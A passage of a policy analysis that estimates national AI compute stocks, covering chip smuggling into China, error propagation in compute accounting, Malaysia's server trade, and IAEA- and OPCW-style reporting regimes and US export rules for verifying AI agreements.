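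Chip smuggling into China can no longer be flatly denied. Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun have pleaded guilty in American smuggling cases, and Taiwanese prosecutors have charged an Nvidia manager. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the equipment installed at a Chinese data centre included a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in the models. This is weaker evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies can train models on chips they rent abroad.

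Nvidia still disputes the largest suspected case, Megaspeed. Jensen Huang says Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, and Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the warehouses it checked later. If Huang is right, Epoch AI should remove the Megaspeed row, which would lower the hand calculation to 430,000 H100e but still leave smuggling as a major source of China's computing power.

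Nvidia has since acted as though the risk is serious. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The instruction followed the American licensing rule of November 2026, so it may reflect legal caution more than a change of mind about past smuggling.

### Three per cent of the world's compute, a third of China's

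Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. Both are possible because China has so little of the total. Epoch AI writes that the known cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies 1.2 million H100e from those sources. The smuggled share of the chips in China is then

660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) = 35%.

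ChinaTalk takes its world total of about 20 million H100e from Epoch AI, and the chips inside China were only about 9% of that total.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share of the world's compute | Share of compute inside China |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.5% | 19% |
| 660,000 H100e | 3.3% | 35% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 8% | 57% |

The smuggled share is smaller if the total includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1 million H100e, which would reduce the middle figure from 35% to 23%. Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power fits these numbers fairly well.

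Smuggled chips' share also depends on the kind of work. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided 10% of the training computing power that China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of the computing power for running finished models. Most of the difference comes from the H20, which China bought legally in very large numbers. H100e understates the H20's usefulness for running models, so a third is probably too high an estimate of smuggled chips' share of the computing power for that work.

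## Adding the sources into an account of each country's compute stock

To work out how much computing power a country holds, an analyst has to add smuggled chips to legal imports and domestic production, then subtract chips that have left the country or stopped working.

### The formula

With everything in H100 equivalents (H100e), the sum for one year is

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − retirements.

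Smuggled imports need a separate term because official records often leave them out or describe them falsely. The term is negative for a country that smugglers ship chips out of.

| Term | Best source | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Last year's account | Every earlier mistake |
| Domestic production | Company filings and analysts' estimates | For China, about 40% too high or 20% too low |
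| Legal imports | Revenue from chips made for one country; elsewhere, customs totals | 15% to 25% for China; up to a factor of four from customs totals |
| Smuggled imports | Known cases scaled up, or sellers counted in China | More than a factor of two either way |
| Exports | Customs records | Tiny for China, very large for Malaysia |
| Retirements | Operators' asset registers, which are private | Probably a few per cent of the stock |

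Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, and so does smuggling between countries. The world's stock is therefore all the chips ever made minus those retired, and the national accounts should add up to that total. If they add up to more, someone has counted chips twice. This check is useful for catching large mistakes, but a 5% error in a world total of 20 million H100e is a million H100e, more than half of what China probably holds.

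The unaccounted-for quantity is the stock that the records imply minus the stock that someone counts. For Megaspeed, it is about 50,000 GPUs, because the customs records imply that many more than Nvidia counted. Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar figure for uranium and plutonium.

When the records imply more chips than a count finds, the gap can mean diversion, late deliveries, unreported scrapping or a bad count. A count higher than the implied stock means the country has chips that are missing from the records. Nobody has published a full count of any country's AI chips, so researchers can only calculate a national stock from the records and estimate how wrong it might be.

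### How errors build up

Suppose a country acquires 100,000, 250,000 and 625,000 H100e in three successive years. That growth of 2.5 times a year matches the growth in worldwide sales since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If each year's figure has a typical error of 10% and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is

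√(10,000² + 25,000² + 62,500²) ≈ 68,000 H100e,

or 7% of 975,000. If the same mistake affects all three years, nothing cancels and the error is 97,500, the full 10%. Independent errors over five years of equal flows would shrink to 4.5%, but when sales grow this fast the latest year dominates and there is less to gain from averaging.

Many errors in estimates of AI chips repeat from year to year, because an analyst who uses the wrong conversion rate for Huawei's chips, or guesses the wrong detection rate for smugglers, will usually do so every year. Epoch AI had to correct for this in its smuggling model, which splits 2025 into the periods before, during and after the American ban on the H20. Drawing a separate random number for each period made the 2025 total look more certain than the 2024 one, so Epoch added a shared random factor that moves the estimates for all three periods together.

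An error also stays in the account until someone counts the chips. If an analyst misses 50,000 chips smuggled in 2024, the totals for 2025 and 2026 will be too low as well, even if the figures for chips added in those years are perfect.

### China at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e of legal imports and domestic production. Epoch also estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled, which brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or about 1.9 million with the median smuggling estimate. This range is a little too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 1.2 million figure.

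ChinaTalk gives a range for every term:

| China, end of 2025 | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total inside China | 1.82 million | not given |
| Remote access abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The total inside China is between about 1.4 and 2.7 million if the errors in the first three rows are independent, and between 1.1 and 3.0 million if they all go in the same direction. Smuggling causes almost all of the uncertainty at the top of the range. At the bottom, domestic production matters slightly more, so better figures from Chinese chipmakers would mostly help to rule out the low totals.

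ChinaTalk's figure for legal and domestic chips is higher than Epoch AI's, mainly because it includes chips from nine smaller Chinese designers. Together these add about 204,000 H100e, including about 70,500 from Alibaba's T-Head, the largest of the nine. Epoch AI's ownership data cover only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips. The two accounts otherwise agree closely, but ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weak evidence that those figures are right.

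ChinaTalk's headline total for China is 2.8 million H100e, which coincidentally matches the top of the range based on Epoch AI's figures. ChinaTalk's total includes the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies use in other countries, while the Epoch-based figure covers only chips inside China.

Some more independent evidence comes from a companion article, in which ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after they had finished. Still, ChinaTalk is confident in its number only to within an order of magnitude, so such a close match must be partly luck.

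According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) at the end of 2025. An H100 manages about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers and two on 8-bit numbers. The total would equal about 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations, which would fit the account well, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations, which would be too low to cover even the legal and domestic chips. The comment doesn't specify the bit length or whether the total includes smuggled chips.

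The account of China's compute stock could change quickly. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the US licensing rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s. Each H200 counts as about one H100e, so a year of licensed sales could have increased the stock inside China by half. Actual deliveries were far smaller. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would add about a third to the 2025 total, but only if the account includes Hong Kong in China's total.

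### Huawei's output and the dies from TSMC

When Huawei makes an Ascend chip in China and sells it to a Chinese company, the finished chip never crosses a border, so it doesn't appear in trade statistics. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers. It found reports of Huawei offering "low thousands" of them abroad, but doubts that foreign sales have been large, because most foreign buyers can get better American chips. It also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which may be wrong.

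Some of the parts do cross borders, including dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits. US rules have kept Huawei from buying advanced dies from TSMC since 2020, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all.

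ChinaTalk's figures suggest how much those dies mattered. It estimates that China had acquired about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two:

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies.

TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of this. The comparison is rough, since some dies fail during packaging and Huawei also buys dies from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But much of the production counted as domestic in the account probably began as dies imported from Taiwan.

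Customs records would have been little help in identifying the dies. They would have been classified as ordinary integrated circuits, under the same code as processors for phones and cars, and the buyer on the paperwork wasn't Huawei. Even if an analyst identified them, adding them to Huawei's output would count the same silicon twice, as an import in one year and as a finished chip in the next. The simplest method is to count only finished chips and keep a separate tally of dies as a check on how many chips Huawei could have made.

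Such a tally would also help with forecasts, since Huawei's stockpile of dies is finite. IFP estimated that a million licensed chips would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic output of around 250,000 H100e, about half of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei alone sold in 2025. IFP may have used a stricter definition of domestic manufacture or a different measure of computing power, but a shrinking stock of foreign dies and memory would also reduce output.

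### Wear, retirement and storage

Neither account of China subtracts broken or scrapped chips. ChinaTalk acknowledges that it makes no allowance for chips that have burned out.

Failed or retired chips probably make little difference to the world total, because most AI chips are new. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips more than three years old provide about 3% of all capacity sold to date. If 5% of the working stock failed each year, the surviving stock would be about 4% smaller than cumulative sales.

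China's chips are older on average. The A100s, A800s and H800s that it bought legally before the rules tightened in late 2023 come to about 217,000 H100e, or 12% of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside the country. If half of them no longer work, the total is about 110,000 H100e too high. Smuggled chips may also fail sooner, or stay broken for longer, because Nvidia won't service them.

There is very little evidence of how many chips are actually retired. Epoch AI relied on assumptions for CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power. It assumed that CoreWeave retired half of its 17,000 GPUs from 2022 during the following year, that it retired no newer chips in 2024, and that it would retire none in 2026 because demand for older chips is still strong. A retired chip may also have been resold, in which case it still exists but has a new owner or is in another country.

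Chips that are waiting to be installed create a much larger gap. If chips take six months to go from sale to operation, about 12 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly 20 million sold. Anyone who compared sales with a count of running chips would find about 8 million H100e unaccounted for, even if none had been diverted or lost. The count has to include chips in warehouses, or be compared with total sales from several months earlier.

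### Why Malaysia is harder

China keeps almost all the AI chips it gets, so its account is mainly an addition. Many of the chips that enter Malaysia leave again, so its account depends on subtracting one large and uncertain number from another. Suppose 300,000 GPUs enter and 200,000 leave, and each figure has an independent error of 15%. The error in the difference is

√(45,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 54,000 GPUs,

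which is more than half of the 100,000 that stay.

The real figures are at least as uncertain. Malaysia imported about $18.3 billion of computers in 2025. If AI hardware made up between half and three-quarters of that, at $34,000 to $50,000 per GPU, between 183,000 and 404,000 GPUs arrived. This estimate leaves out boards that importers declared as computer parts, and Malaysia's imports of parts came to another $7.1 billion.

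The export side is worse. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade. The missing exports would amount to 94,000 H100e if they were H100s at $34,000 each, or about 147,000 H100e if they were B200s at $50,000 each. An analyst who used each country's own customs records would count these chips in both countries.

Server assembly causes another problem. A Malaysian factory might import 1,000 boards with eight GPUs each for $200 million, put them into servers, and export the servers for $270 million. No chips stay in Malaysia. But the boards enter under the customs code for computer parts and leave under the code for computers, so an analyst who looked only at computers would see 8,000 GPUs leaving and none arriving. If the analyst combined both codes, exports would still exceed imports by $70 million, which at $34,000 per GPU looks like 2,000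 extra GPUs leaving. An account in dollars therefore understates Malaysia's stock, and the error grows as its factories assemble more servers. Counting GPUs instead of dollars would avoid this error, but only if every importer and exporter recorded how many GPUs were in each shipment.

Malaysia's opening stock was small, so these errors affect the total more than they would if the opening stock were large and well measured. Different reasonable choices could easily put the estimate at zero or at several hundred thousand H100e. The Malaysian government could make a much better estimate than outsiders, because it can read individual customs entries and ask data centres what they have installed.

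### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Its estimates avoid the subtraction problem because they begin with sales. At the end of 2025, it estimates, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

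Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer sold. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates. It then compares the results with the customers' reported equipment spending. Meta's share, for example, looked too low given its rapidly growing spending, so Epoch AI raised it from 11% to about 13%.

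Big customers also pay less per chip. If customers with half of the market get a discount of 5% to 10%, each dollar buys them 3% to 6% more chips than the average price implies. Epoch AI adjusts for this. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips is listed under "other" owners, mainly smaller cloud companies. This is the least detailed part of the data, but it matters most for tracing diverted chips because most of the known smuggling went through companies of this kind.

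The 5% for China excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI now has a separate category for them, "China (smuggled)", which users of its online graph must switch on. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 H100e would bring China to almost 9%. The ownership data also exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent from others.

These percentages don't show where the chips are. Oracle rents computing power in Johor, Malaysia, to ByteDance, so those chips have an American owner, a Malaysian location and a Chinese user. Cloud companies know where their chips are but seldom publish the locations. According to a research paper quoted in TIME, the distribution of GPUs among cloud regions is "treated as highly confidential information".

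In October 2026 Epoch AI launched another dataset, which uses customs and production records to estimate where chips ended up. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises the result, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, end of 2025 | 71% for the five largest companies | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
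| Location, from customs and production records since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Access, end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | not given | About 14% |

The American figures in the first two rows are nearly the same, but they cover different chips. The five companies have many chips in data centres abroad, while other companies, such as CoreWeave and xAI, own large numbers of chips in the United States. These two groups of chips happen to be about the same size.

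China's 5% and 10% are easier to reconcile. Counting smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers would raise the 5% to nearly 10%, and China's import records may include smuggled servers whose exporters lied about the destination. But the customs dataset also covers part of 2026, so the two figures may not match exactly.

### From a national total to one hidden cluster

The precision that an agreement would need depends on what it restricts. If a country's stock has a 90% range of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e, the smallest gap that inspectors could reliably detect is about 1.3 million, the width of the range. (This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that inspectors count the declared chips perfectly, and that they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real gap.)

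The account is accurate enough to answer some questions. If the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had between five and ten times as much computing power as China had within its borders. No plausible error in the account would put China ahead. Inspectors could also enforce a cap of 5 million H100e on China with some confidence, but not a cap of 2 million, because 2 million is in the middle of the estimated range for China's stock.

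Training runs are much smaller. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a banned training run that needs 100,000 H100s. A government could put them in one place or divide them among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think splitting the run might be practical for a determined government, even if it raised the cost by 30%.

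| What inspectors want to detect | H100e | Error they could tolerate in a total of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| A year of licensed H200 sales, at the maximum | 1 million | ±27% |
| One large training run | 100,000 | ±2.7% |
| One hidden cluster | 5,000 | ±0.13% |

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's worldwide shipments was within 2% of the company's own figure, partly by luck. No other estimate in the account is nearly as accurate, and none could reveal a cluster of 5,000 chips. The current uncertainty about China's stock equals 260 such clusters.

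The account also has to become more precise over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by about a factor of three each year. The world's stock of computing power has also been tripling each year. If both trends continued, the share of the world's stock needed for a fixed capability would shrink about tenfold each year. This would be less of a problem for an agreement that restricted only the most advanced models, since the largest training runs have been growing too.

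Even large errors can look small next to current production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, slightly more than the central estimate of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025. If the account missed 5% of that quarter's TPUs, the missing compute would equal that of a 100,000-chip training run.

### Satellites, power and data-centre records

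Observers can also estimate computing power from data centres. They find a site in satellite images or planning documents, estimate its electricity supply, and multiply by the computing power that each megawatt supports. Epoch AI's work on CoreWeave shows that this method can be accurate when a company publishes good data. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. A large data centre in Abilene, Texas, holds about 864 H100e per megawatt, and the same ratio would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI's more detailed estimate was 781,000, only 6% higher.

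The ratio depends on which chips are inside, though. CoreWeave's figures imply that each H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and network, and Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for a B200. A hundred megawatts could therefore run 68,000 H100s, or 48,000 B200s, equivalent to about 110,000 H100e. Satellite images don't show which chips are installed. Epoch AI's early estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which relied on images of two sites, was 1.8 times what Amazon later reported.

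Coverage is an even bigger limitation in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of the performance of known AI supercomputers at 15%, but that figure can't be scaled up to a national total because researchers may have found a different proportion of the systems in each country.

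A lower bound can still be useful. If researchers verified 1.6 million H100e in Chinese data centres, they would know that the 1.2 million from legal imports and Epoch AI's figure for domestic production didn't cover all of China's compute, and they wouldn't have to rely on claims by smugglers or prosecutors. Data-centre records are also the best way to check domestic production, which never crosses a border. Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world. With enough estimates like this, researchers could test whether there are as many Huawei chips as analysts believe.

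These methods mostly fail for small hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts in 2023, and AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity, so a cluster of that size could sit inside an ordinary data centre. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since fewer than 20 plants make the chips.

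Chips that report their location could help too. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in location verification. In one version, a chip responds to signals from servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Analysts could then compare the account's figure for each country with the number of chips that responded from there. But a chip that stopped responding might be broken, in storage or in a smuggler's data centre, and the method would miss older chips that can't report their location.

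## What an international body could require states and companies to report

Researchers have to estimate how many AI chips each country holds because no treaty requires governments to declare them. Governments do have to declare nuclear material and certain chemicals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what exporters and importers report about nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for chemicals.

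### The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to report its uranium and plutonium to the IAEA. When a plant in one country ships fuel assemblies to a reactor in another, each operator tells its national authority. Both governments must then report the change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The IAEA matches the shipment with the receipt and asks for an explanation if only one side has reported it.

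The IAEA also checks what is in the buildings. Operators usually take a physical inventory once a year, inspectors verify it, and the IAEA calculates

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory.

At plants that handle powders and liquids, the recorded and measured amounts of material almost never match, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, or 80 kilograms a year if the plant extracts 8 tonnes. If inspectors accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real loss, they could detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more at such a plant. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai plant was short of 206 kilograms, about 3% of all the plutonium it had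 extracted since 1977. Japan later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay. The IAEA therefore uses seals, cameras and visits as well as accounts.

AI chips are like nuclear fuel assemblies in that each has a serial number. Inspectors can therefore count them, and the records should balance exactly if the reporting is honest. This makes them much easier to track than nuclear material in powder form.

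The IAEA's rules for equipment may be an even closer model. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules from 1997, countries report their exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months and state where the buyer intends to use it. Importing countries have to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks. A similar rule for AI servers would make exporters name the data centre as well as the country.

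The nuclear system doesn't require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to declare everything they hold. Copying that exemption for chips would be a mistake, because it would leave out the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI computing power.

### Chemical declarations that don't match

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Each year governments declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they traded with each partner country. Guidance from the OPCW (2022) defines a transfer discrepancy as a difference between the two countries' totals that exceeds the annual declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. If the exporter declares 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, an importer's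 total of 60 is a discrepancy, but 75 counts as a match.

Even with that tolerance, most of the larger transfers don't match. The latest figures come from the OPCW (2025), and the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives the earlier ones:

| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | Trade in 2019 | Trade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers declared | 1,603 | 1,613 |
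| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with a discrepancy | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| Countries involved in discrepancies | 92 | 89 |

OPCW (2017) reviewed governments' explanations for mismatches between the chemical imports and exports they had reported for 2015. The most common cause was that countries had put the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting guidelines into national law in different ways. For example, one country might count a mixture with a low concentration of a chemical, while its trading partner's law leaves it out.

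Mismatches this common are poor evidence of cheating. If 70% of honest transfers and all dishonest ones fail to match, a mismatch raises the odds that a transfer is dishonest by a factor of only 1.4. The discrepancy rate barely changed in four years, even though the OPCW follows up with governments.

Schedule 1 declarations are far more consistent. The sender and recipient both declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the recipient declared the other. Governments have to notify the OPCW of each of these transfers in advance, instead of adding up a year's trade afterwards. There are also few such transfers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests a chip agreement should require a report on each shipment as well as an annual total.

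Inspections of chemical plants also reveal many errors unrelated to weapons. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. In 108 cases it recommended that the host country add information to its declarations, and three sites turned out not to qualify for inspection.

### What makes chips easier or harder to track

Chips are easier to account for than chemicals in several ways. Fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones, and each chip has an identification number that software can read. Governments could also agree on a list of chip models, which would avoid the kind of arguments that arise over dilute chemical mixtures.

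The industry's rapid growth is a much bigger problem. The OPCW published its comparison of 2023 declarations in November 2025, 23 months after the year ended. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, it will grow about tenfold in 23 months. A chip agreement would need monthly reports like the IAEA's.

Resale also makes reporting difficult. Reactor operators rarely sell their fuel to traders, but a server can pass through several small companies that have no experience of reporting. Making the seller responsible for the server until the buyer confirms receipt would help, because it would give the seller a reason to insist on the paperwork.

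The first declaration may be the hardest to verify, because there is no earlier account to compare it with. A country that hid some of its chips at that stage could keep its later reports consistent with the false declaration. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and had amended that declaration 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a production plant and four research sites. By then the OPCW had raised 26 issues about the declaration, and only seven had been resolved.

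### Proposals for AI agreements

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists customs data analysis among the checks that one country can make on another without its consent. The paper notes that the country being checked could evade this by making chips at home or using older ones. China could do both, since it has Huawei's chips and Nvidia chips bought before the export controls.

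Scher and Thiergart would start tracking chips at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling the chips' chain of custody, the record of who has held each one. Inspectors would pick chips from the makers' records and ask the current holders to show them.

Sampling could find losses far too small to show up in national totals. Suppose a country has 1.9 million H100s on the makers' lists and has hidden 5,000 of them, or 0.26%. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden chip, inspectors would need to sample

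ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0026) ≈ 1,140 chips.

Sampling is less reliable when honest owners can't account for all their chips. If 1% of their chips are missing because they broke or someone lost the paperwork, a sample of 1,140 would include about 11 of these and three hidden chips. Inspectors couldn't conclude that any of the 14 were hidden, because a sample could include 14 innocent cases by chance. They would need a sample of more than 17,000, and would have to know precisely what share of chips go missing for innocent reasons. Sampling also works only for chips on the list, so it would miss Huawei's output unless China supplied records too.

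In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published a draft treaty that would add continuous on-site verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require countries to keep any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors or monitoring equipment would check how its operators use it. This would provide information that trade records can't, but 16 H100s fill only two ordinary servers, so the body would have to deal with a huge number of small owners.

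Together these proposals imply five sets of reports:

| Who reports | What they report | How the body could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and packaging plants | Chips that pass testing, by designer | Inspectors on site; supplies of memory |
| Chip designers and server builders | Identification numbers and first buyers | Factory output; audited revenue |
| Governments | Each export and import, with the recipient | The other government's report |
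| Data-centre operators | Chips installed, resold, broken or scrapped | Random sampling; electricity use |
| Cloud companies | Large customers and their parent companies | Contracts and access logs |

The second set would improve most on the present records, because it would let inspectors link a chip in a data centre to its first sale.

### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has begun to collect some of this information for its own use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, creates two licence requirements, one based on where the chips go and one based on who uses them.

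Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS should therefore get either a licence application or a report for each lawful shipment to Johor, Malaysia, though between 2023 and November 2026 it often got neither.

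The second requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. Companies with a parent there count too. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or about 95 servers. At $34,000 per GPU they would cost $26 million. The same threshold is only about 330 B200s.

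Data centres count together if they are linked, which according to Morrison Foerster means that their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would struggle to train one large model across the sites without crossing the threshold, because the training would probably link them, but it could easily run finished models for customers.

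Whether a data centre has to report also depends on whether its Chinese customers are counted together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as computing power provided to "companies", while EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) says "a company". On the second reading, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without having to report it.

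The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a reason to find out and record who their customers' parent companies are.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, are exempt. The exemption could be large, because ByteDance runs some of the world's biggest recommender systems and also trains chatbots. The same chips can do both, so BIS would need an operator's logs to tell whether a declared use was true.

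The rule is a sharp change in American policy. BIS had held since 2009 that export controls didn't apply to renting out computing power, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold may change.

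BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures ranging from import restrictions to tighter chip licensing. That may get faster results than an international body could. The IAEA, for example, can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there. Still, the rule is a poor start for a shared system, because it relies on US threats and the reports go only to Washington. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the rule came out as President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. Singapore's government responded that it doesn't condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, but it was still asking local firms how the rule would affect them.

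A separate American rule already covered chip factories and packaging companies. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), came out three months after the discovery of TSMC's silicon in a Huawei chip became public. It presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports tied to "authorised" designers, a temporary status for companies seeking full approval. These reports are the closest thing yet to the factory reports that Scher and Thiergart want, but they leave out fully approved designers, whose output is the biggest gap in public knowledge.

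### Malaysia's permits and new product codes

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin or moving them through the country. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

The permits cover shipments leaving Malaysia, for which records are weakest. Together with the new American licences, they should give officials a record of lawful shipments into and out of the country. Comparing the permits with China's record of server imports from Malaysia would be an obvious check, but neither government publishes enough for outsiders to do it.

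A trader could also argue that the permit rule doesn't apply to an Nvidia server because the server isn't "of American origin". Customs forms often give Taiwan as the country of origin, because that is where the builder assembled it. Like any other rule, this one depends on honest declarations.

A product code for AI chips would make all of these records easier to use. The World Customs Organization revises the international six-digit codes about every five years. Governments have already settled the contents of the next edition, which takes effect in January 2028, so any code that isn't in it will probably have to wait until about 2033. Individual countries can act sooner by adding their own digits. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of AI chips, including the H200, and defined the group by TPP and memory bandwidth, so importers already have to sort some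 AI hardware by computing power on American customs forms.

If Taiwan and Malaysia both adopted such a definition, analysts could compare their figures for AI servers without guessing how much of heading 8471 is laptops. But customs officers can't tell a server's TPP by looking at it, so they would need a list of models, which someone would have to update several times a year.

### Tracking chips after delivery

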